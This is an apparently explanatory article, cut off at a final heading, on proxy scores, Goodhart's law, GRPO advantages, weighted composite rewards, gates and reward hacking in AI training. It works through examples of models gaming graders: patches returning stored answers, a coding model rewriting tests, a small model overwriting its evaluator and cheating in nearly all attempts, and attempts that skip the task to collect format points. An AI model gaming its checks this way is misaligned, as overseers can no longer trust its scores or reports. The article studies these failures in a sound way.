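# Weighted composite scores, reputation weights and reward ceilings in AI evaluation and training

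## Proxy scores, graders and Goodhart's law

A proxy score is a number that stands in for a quality that is impossible or too expensive to measure directly. AI developers use proxy scores to rank finished models and to train new ones. In both cases, a gap between the score and the quality can lead them to the wrong model. The gap is a bigger problem in training than in ranking, because each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

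Suppose a function in a software project should sort a list of dates but sometimes returns them out of order. A language model receives the bug report and a copy of the code, then submits a patch. A program runs the project's tests on the patched code and gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The policy is the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. The grader, which many papers call the "verifier", is the tests together with the program that turns their results into a number. The environment consists of the task, the grader and the tools the policy may use, such as a file editor and a command line. The 1 or 0 is the score, or the reward when training uses it.

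The project's owner wants the dates sorted and nothing else broken. If the tests try only three lists, a patch that recognises those lists and returns stored answers also scores 1. An attempt that passes the grader without doing the intended task is an exploit. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) treats the true quality of a patch as a function that nobody can compute in practice, and calls the difference between it and any score a computer can produce the proxy-quality gap.

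### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the regularity collapses.

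In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks noise that happened to raise them. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, half of any high score is noise on average, so an attempt that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A developer who samples a hundred essays and keeps the one a noisy judge rated highest will probably get a good essay, though a worse one than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem. The regressional variant is the mildest, since in their simple model a higher score still means higher expected quality.

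Extremal failures occur outside the range where someone checked the relation between proxy and goal. The proxy's formula may always have been too simple, with errors too small to notice in ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change at the extremes. Lambert gives the example of reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer. A policy in training can learn to repeat certain rare tokens because doing so raises the predicted rating, even though no reader would want the result.

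The causal variant occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated for an indirect reason and someone then acts on the proxy alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own aims influences the measure. The clearest example in AI scoring is a coding model that rewrites the tests so that its patch will pass. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents that already had different aims from agents whose aims were changed by the incentive. They name the second case after the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. A policy under training fits the cobra story better, because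 the reward shapes what it pursues. The 2022 scaling paper excluded adversarial effects from its measurements on the grounds that its models were too weak for them, and it warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models. A run listed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, supports that caution. In that run, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own evaluator and ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts.

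Real failures often combine these mechanisms, but the remedies differ. Averaging scores from several independent judges reduces the noise that causes the regressional variant, but it doesn't stop a policy from editing the tests.

### How a score becomes a training signal

To rank models, a developer needs only an average score for each. To train one, the developer needs to know which attempts to make more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning and which most open reasoning models now use. For each task the policy makes a group of attempts, say eight. The grader scores each one, and each attempt then receives an advantage:

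A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. An attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. For a group of eight attempts, each graded 1 or 0, the values are as follows.

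| Attempts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, all attempts score the same, so every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, reported this in 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or 15.75%. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), on mathematics with software tools, the figure was 60.7%. The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples others until the batch is full, which required 1.87 times as many attempts in the image-quality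 project. Discarding the groups doesn't show why their scores matched. From the advantages alone, a grader that passes everything looks the same as a task that is too easy, and a grader that fails everything looks the same as a task that is too hard.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that it gives different questions different weight, and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further, claiming that groups split 7 to 1 overwhelm the evenly split groups, from which there is most to learn. The table supports only part of that claim. The lone failure in a 7–1 group does get a very large push, but the absolute advantages in that group sum to 5.3, against 8 for a 4–4 group. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. Dividing therefore narrows the evenly split group's lead from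 about 2.3 times to 1.5 times but does not reverse it. This agrees with *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that for right-or-wrong rewards under GRPO, the size of the update equals the group's standard deviation. For scores with several parts, too, how strongly training pushes depends on the spread of scores within a group as well as their level.

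### Observed reward, true reward and the two kinds of error

The formula uses only the grader's verdicts. Suppose one of eight patches sorts the dates correctly, but the grader rejects it because a test requires the exact wording of an error message. Another patch returns the stored answers and passes, and the other six fail. The exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, and the only real fix gets −0.38, the same as the six failures.

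This calls for two averages. The observed reward of a policy is the average score it gets from the grader in use. Its true reward is the average it would get from a faultless grader. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call them verifier reward and oracle reward, and plot both through training. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass, and the false-negative rate the share of correct attempts that fail, so for a pass-or-fail grader

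observed reward = true reward × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true reward) × false-positive rate.

If a policy fixes 60% of bugs, and its grader rejects 20% of correct patches and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the observed reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the false-positive rate rises to 30%, the observed reward becomes 0.60, which equals the true reward even though 24% of the grader's verdicts are now wrong. A match between average observed reward and average true reward is therefore weak evidence that a grader works. With either false-positive rate, a perfect policy would have an observed reward of only 0.80, because the grader would still reject 20% of its correct patches.

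Whether a grader more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends largely on what it checks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Tests for code tend to accept wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had wrongly rejected the rest.

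True reward is difficult to define because somebody has to decide what a faultless grader would accept. Gupta and Joshi note that a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the answer. Outside toy settings, a faultless grader seldom exists. Egashira and colleagues ran their main experiments on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a computer can calculate the true reward for them at every step.

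### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues also distinguish between random and systematic grader errors, which matters for interpreting much of the evidence about training. An error is random if its probability depends only on the true verdict, not on anything else about the task or the attempt. The error rates then stay constant however the policy changes. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the task or the attempt, such as its format, its language, a particular word, or closeness to the right answer. The error rates then change as the policy changes its outputs.

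The advantage formula shows why random and systematic errors affect training differently. Under random errors, a correct attempt still passes more often than a wrong one if the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, a condition that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses. Some groups will push the policy towards wrong attempts that passed by luck, but over many groups only the pushes towards correct attempts have something in common. A systematic false positive rewards wrong attempts that share a feature. If a grader passes every answer that contains the word "python", one of the faults that Egashira and colleagues planted, each group in which some attempts contain the word and others fail without it pushes the policy towards writing it.

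By contrast, a policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. Egashira and colleagues had a grader reject correct answers that used a particular formatting mark, and the policy could avoid these rejections by dropping the mark, without making its arithmetic worse.

Training can only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally, so some systematic false positives cause no trouble. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A grader fault that the policy never triggers is harmless for that policy, but may not be for a more capable one. The stored-answer patch is systematic because it passes the same tests every time, so the only open question is whether the policy ever tries it.

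### What counts as reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" loosely for any cheating on a score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition: reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. They then asked when this could happen at all. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

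proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′).

In words, some move that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, while the true reward scores it lower, 1 to 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. Leaving rooms out is safe here only if their combined value is no more than that of any single room included.

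Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or if both rank every policy in the same order. Nearly every practical score is therefore hackable. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a policy with low proxy and high true reward is as much evidence of hackability as one with high proxy and low true reward, though training may never reach the first and may well reach the second.

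*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy brings the true reward below the starting policy's level. Suppose training lifts a model's observed reward from 0.3 to 0.9 and its true reward from 0.3 to 0.5, while a policy that fixed 70% of bugs honestly would have scored 0.7 on both. By the 2024 definition, no hacking took place, because the true reward rose. By the 2022 definition, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks the trained model above the honest policy when its true reward is lower. The 2022 definition seems more useful for finding faulty graders, because it covers scores that overstate progress as well as those that hide a decline.

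Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, although both produce good scores in training and disappointing results afterwards. As Lambert explains, an overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it scores worse on new examples even under the same measure. A model that hacks its reward has become better at the proxy, and the improvement carries over to new examples. For instance, a model that has learned to edit the tests will also edit them when given bugs it has never seen. Testing on new tasks with the old grader therefore exposes overfitting but can miss reward hacking entirely. To detect reward hacking, someone has to score the same attempts with a better grader.

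## How a weighted sum rewards the wrong behaviour

Many graders check more than one thing. A research assistant should answer the question, keep to the requested format, cite its sources and be brief, yet a developer who wants to rank or train the model needs a single number. Akhbari calls the step from several scores to one scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

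Each m is a component score, usually between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. The weights normally add up to 1, and the total S is the composite score.

### Weights as rates of exchange

If component i rises by x, the total rises by wᵢx, and a fall of (wᵢ/wⱼ)x in component j cancels that gain exactly. The ratio wᵢ/wⱼ is therefore the rate at which a gain on one component makes up for a loss on the other. If a developer gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and format a weight of 0.2, perfect formatting is worth 0.4 of a correct answer on every task, though the developer may only have meant that correctness matters more.

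Suppose the research assistant's grader uses the weights below. An honest attempt solves the task with probability p and does fairly well on the other criteria. The model can instead skip the task and hand in a short, tidy note that has flawless references but never answers the question.

| Component | Weight | Honest attempt | Skipping the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 0.5 | p | 0 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
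| Citations | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected total | | 0.5p + 0.37 | 0.50 |

Skipping scores higher when 0.5p + 0.37 is less than 0.50, or when p is below 0.26. This threshold is the 0.13 that honest work loses on the three side components, divided by the task's weight of 0.5. A larger task weight lowers the threshold. If the task's weight is 0.8 and the other three are reduced in proportion, the threshold drops to 0.065. It stays above zero as long as the side components have some weight and honest work loses something on them.

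This problem affects the hard tasks, where the developer most wants the model to improve. Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts at such a task, seven honest attempts fail and one skips. The policy would learn nothing from this group if the grader checked only whether the task was solved. The composite, however, gives each honest failure 0.37 and the skipped attempt 0.50. Under GRPO, the skipped attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get with a pass-or-fail grader.

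### Gates

In this example the developer doesn't value format for its own sake, because a well-formatted non-answer is useless. No weighted sum can express that. A gate can, by multiplying the rest of the score by the component that has to come first:

S = solved × (0.5 + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × brevity)

Skipping now scores 0. An honest attempt scores 0.87p on average, which is more than 0 for any task the model has some chance of solving. Format, citations and brevity still affect the scores of successful attempts, and the model can still trade one for another in those attempts.

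The gate makes the training signal sparser, because the policy learns nothing, even about formatting, from a group in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts per group, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is 9% at p = 0.26, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Errors in the "solved" check also matter more, because a wrong answer that passes it gains up to 1 point under the gate, compared with 0.5 under the sum.

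OpenEnv, an open-source library for building training environments, offers both designs. Its *Rubrics* documentation describes a WeightedSum, whose weights must add up to 1, and a Gate, which returns 0 when a component scores below a threshold and otherwise returns the component's score. A threshold below 1 makes the signal less sparse. In one example, code that passes fewer than half of its tests gets 0, and code that passes at least half gets partial credit. A third container, Sequential, runs checks in order and returns 0 as soon as one check does, without running the rest.

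A gate affects only what comes after it, so its position matters. The documentation's first weighted sum gives 0.7 to the share of tests passed and 0.3 to a style check that looks for runs of blank lines. An empty file has no blank lines, so it scores 0.3. Another example puts a compilation gate inside a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. The gate is then just another component, so a tidy program scores 0.3 if it doesn't compile and 0.5 if it compiles but fails every test. The full environment in the same documentation puts the gate before the sum, so a program that doesn't compile scores 0. A tidy program that compiles but fails every test still scores 0.3 there, unless the developer adds a second gate on the tests.

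### Effective weights

A stated weight is the value of a full point on a component, but attempts seldom differ by a full point, so a component's effective weight is its stated weight times its spread. Suppose that in one group a component with a weight of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.02, while another with a weight of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical difference moves the total by 0.014 on the first component and by 0.04 on the second. If the two vary independently, the component with the smaller weight produces 89% of the variance in the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, also warns that components with high variance can dominate both the total and the advantage, whatever the developer intended.

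GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct this, because it rescales the total without changing the proportions between components. Dr. GRPO doesn't change them either.

Effective weights also shift during training. A pass-or-fail component with pass rate p has a spread of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the model solves 2% of tasks and gets the format right half the time, solving, weighted at 0.5, has an effective weight of 0.07, while format, weighted at 0.2, has an effective weight of 0.10. Format counts for more than solving until the model has nearly mastered the format, and then its effective weight falls close to zero.

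Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed to normalise each component before adding. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes

A = Σ wₖ × (rₖ − meanₖ) / standard deviationₖ

where the mean and standard deviation are those of component k within the group. It then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't enlarge the updates. Every component that varies at all now has a spread of 1 in each group, and its effective weight equals its stated weight. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used the method to train a search agent.

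Liu and colleagues address a different problem, the loss of information when GRPO normalises a total. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two attempts. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. Under GDPO, earning both gives twice the advantage. They also claim that GDPO recovers a signal from some groups whose totals tie, such as three attempts where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. Their own formula contradicts this, because with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero.

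Normalising separately doesn't remove the incentive to skip, and can strengthen it. The next table uses the research assistant example again, with a group in which one honest attempt solves the task, six honest attempts fail and one attempt skips.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before batch rescaling | Advantage under GRPO with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
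| Solves the task (1) | 0.87 | +2.56 | +1.13 | +2.65 |
| Honest failure (6) | 0.37 | −0.48 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Skips the task (1) | 0.50 | +0.31 | +1.13 | −0.38 |

Under GDPO, the skipped attempt gets as large a push as the only correct answer. Its format score is 1 against 0.9, but normalising makes that gap as large as the one between solving the task and failing it. The example exaggerates the effect, since real honest attempts would differ among themselves in format, so normalising would enlarge the gap less. But normalising also enlarges noise. If a component's spread of 0.02 comes from a judging model's inconsistency, GDPO multiplies that inconsistency by 50.

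Liu and colleagues found a related limit in training. Halving the weight on answer length barely changed how often answers ran too long, so they used a gate that rewards short answers only when they are correct. Normalising each reward separately makes the weights reflect the rewards' intended influence, but this helps only if a weighted sum is the right way to combine them.

### Qualities the score leaves out

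A weighted sum gives zero weight to anything nobody measures, so even the smallest gain on a measured component outweighs any loss on an unmeasured one.

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts first. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by exam results, for instance, should expect them to spend less time on whatever the exam leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the result over to AI. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each, and the score covers only some of them. The owner gives each quality a weight w, and the score gives each measured quality a weight r. The agent acts on a mixture:

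- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent's behaviour follows the score instead of the owner's goals. The agent gives unmeasured qualities the least weight relative to the weight the owner gives them. Wang and Huang prove that, if every quality gets some effort, each unmeasured quality gets less than the owner would choose.

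Suppose a coding model divides its effort among correctness, readability and security, and the owner values all three equally. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the owner would want a third of the effort spent on each. The score gives correctness and readability the same weights as the owner does but leaves out security. With λ = 0.5, the model spends 44% of its effort on each measured quality and 11% on security, and total value to the owner falls by 4%. With λ = 0.9, security gets 0.5% of the effort and total value falls by 14%. A summary figure can therefore understate the drop in a single quality.

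Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the weight the agent acts on divided by the owner's weight. They claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but the coding example contradicts this. If the score gave correctness and readability 90% of their true weight, with λ = 0.5, each would have an index of 0.95, yet each would get 44% of the effort instead of a third, because security had lost much more weight. The index can still rank equally valued qualities by risk, provided the developer can list them, which is hardest for qualities nobody thought to measure.

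The model assumes that an agent's relevant qualities grow roughly with the square of its number of tools, because tools interact in pairs, while developers add checks more slowly. If every pair interacts and developers write five checks per tool, the checks cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. These figures assume that every interaction needs its own check. One test of the final outcome can cover many interactions, so real coverage may decline much more slowly.

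The abstract calls reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The proof assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, but care taken to pass strict tests may also make code more secure. The proof also compares the agent with an ideal allocation of effort, and an unmeasured quality can fall short of that ideal and still be better than before training.

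Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete score leaves the owner worse off than at the start. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the owner's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits how high they can all be at once. The score depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to maximize it. Their first theorem states that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute the score includes.

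Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the score counts only revenue and engagement, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being both start at 7. No attribute can fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Utility |
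|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system moves resources to where they are worth more, so score and utility rise together. Past the midpoint the score keeps rising while utility falls, eventually to below its starting level. A developer who checked only the early part of training would conclude that the score worked.

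A minimum of 0 limits the damage here. The second theorem covers cases with no such limit. It shows that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either unreachable or bad for the owner. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the agent is certain to do harm eventually, which the hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't establish. Actual training usually stops well before the score reaches its maximum, so the model is more useful for showing where continued optimisation leads than for predicting the result of a training run.

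Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant. Every increase in a suitably chosen score then increases utility, but the agent has to know which attributes to hold constant. The second is for the owner to revise the score periodically so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees local improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revisions. In the recommendation example, the owner would need to revise the score around the midpoint.

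### Errors of weight, concept and scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty scores by where the mistake lies. It illustrates this with a city that wants short commutes and, to save fuel, little acceleration.

- In misweighting, the score contains the right components with the wrong relative importance, for instance too small a penalty for acceleration.
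- In an ontological error, the score captures a concept with the wrong quantity. Average speed may replace commute time, although a policy can raise average speed by keeping cars from joining the motorway, where their passengers then sit waiting.
- In a scope error, the score covers only part of the area that matters. If the city monitors speed only on motorways, congestion may move to local streets.

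In the formula, misweighting is a wrong w, an ontological error is a wrong m, and a scope error is a right m measured in too few places. Changing the weights can fix only misweighting. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty scores, and true reward fell for one of the four misweighted scores, three of the four with ontological errors and the single score with a scope error. Nine cases are too few to rank the categories by danger, and the boundaries between them are loose. One score in a simulated epidemic ignored the political cost of restrictions, which Pan and colleagues count as an ontological error, though it could equally be treated as giving that cost a weight of zero. The skipped research task fits none of the three categories well, because its components and weights might all be reasonable and the mistake is adding them together.

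A developer who is unsure of the weights can train a model against many possible sets of them. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy under a starting policy. They then train the model to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption. In one version, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, so the method also shows which weights would do the most damage. This protects against wrong weights, but not against the omission of a quality from the list of features.

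### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Public rankings of language models are often weighted sums too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks language models, gave Claude Fable 5 with a fallback model a score of 60 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June 2026 and 50 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on version 4.3 with a score of 53, which was lower than Claude Fable 5's leading score in June.

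The components had changed in between. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which, as Artificial Analysis put it, models had saturated. When all the leading models score near the maximum, a test has almost no effective weight among them, whatever its stated weight. The same version added tests of long office projects and long documents, and version 4.3 replaced two more tests. The published weights for version 4.3 and for version 5.0.1, which followed in November, are these:

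| Component | What it tests | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 10% | none |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | none |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | none | 15% |
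| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 10% | 10%, revised set |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 10% | 10%, revised set |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at a command line | none | 15% |

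Replacing a test weighted at 10% with another on which a model scores 50 points lower cuts the model's total by 5 points, even though the model has not changed. A total score therefore means little without the composite's version number, and only scores from the same version are comparable.

The weights also determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, which few readers of the ranking would notice. One point of accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up for two points of hallucination. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, worth 0.7 points on the index, and Fable 5.1 made up the difference elsewhere to tie at 53. AutomationBench-AA has a gate that gives a model 0 for any task in which it breaks a guardrail. But the gate applies only within a component worth 5% of the index, so a model that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most 5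 points.

AA-Briefcase's effective weight depends partly on the formula that converts its raw result, an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons, into a score. Artificial Analysis currently subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At the stated weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that for models within the limits, even though the stated weight would stay the same.

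A single total can also hide large differences between a model's component scores. Sebastian Raschka, who collects model profiles, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Moving 15 percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work would raise the total to 30.2.

Claude Fable 5's ten-point drop is not evidence that anyone gamed version 4.1. Artificial Analysis did raise the share of the index that rests on private questions or answers from 40% to 45% in version 4.3, and it gave the prevention of gaming as a reason for its recent changes, but taking a precaution doesn't show that gaming had occurred. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 44 in June, and a later build scored 36 on version 4.3, which suggests that the index had become harder for all models. A model tuned to the public tests should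 lose more points than its rivals as private tests gain weight, but so might a model that is simply worse at the new kinds of task. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty would be a better test.

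## What happens when models are trained on composite scores

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, true value at first rises with the score, then falls as the score keeps rising. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers measured this pattern in trained models and tried the first remedies. Experiments from 2026 use newer models and the kinds of scores developers now train on, such as format checks and rubrics.

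### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, fitted curves to the rise and fall. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

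They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method older than GRPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

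Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

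For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 147 samples per question, and falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more labels gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation takes the policy to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on, because the regressional variant can't produce such a decline.

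Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Developers can also collect new labels during training and update the proxy, which is more expensive. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it. Their setup also can't detect answers that fool human raters, because it treats the gold model's score as the truth.

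*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction. Inside the solid, training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

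For example, suppose answers vary in accuracy x and padding y, both between 0 and 1. The proxy is 2x + y, but the owner's true reward is x − 0.5y, so their gradients are 53° apart. Starting from no accuracy and no padding, training moves in a straight line to x = 1, y = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.75. Accuracy can't rise any further, so training can then increase the proxy only by adding padding, which lowers the true reward to 0.5 at x = 1, y = 1.

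The true reward fell in this way in 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Because the pairs of rewards were randomly generated, the figure is weak evidence of how often proxies designed by people fail.

The proposed remedy is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. The developer has to supply θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. In the example, the steepest gain is 2.24, so with θ = 53° the threshold is 1.79. Moving along the face gains only 1 per unit of distance, so training stops at the turning point.

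This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the proxy in the example had been right, stopping would have given up a sixth of the attainable reward. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Stopping also doesn't find the best policy, which in the example is full accuracy with no padding and has a true reward of 1.

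### Constraints instead of fixed weights

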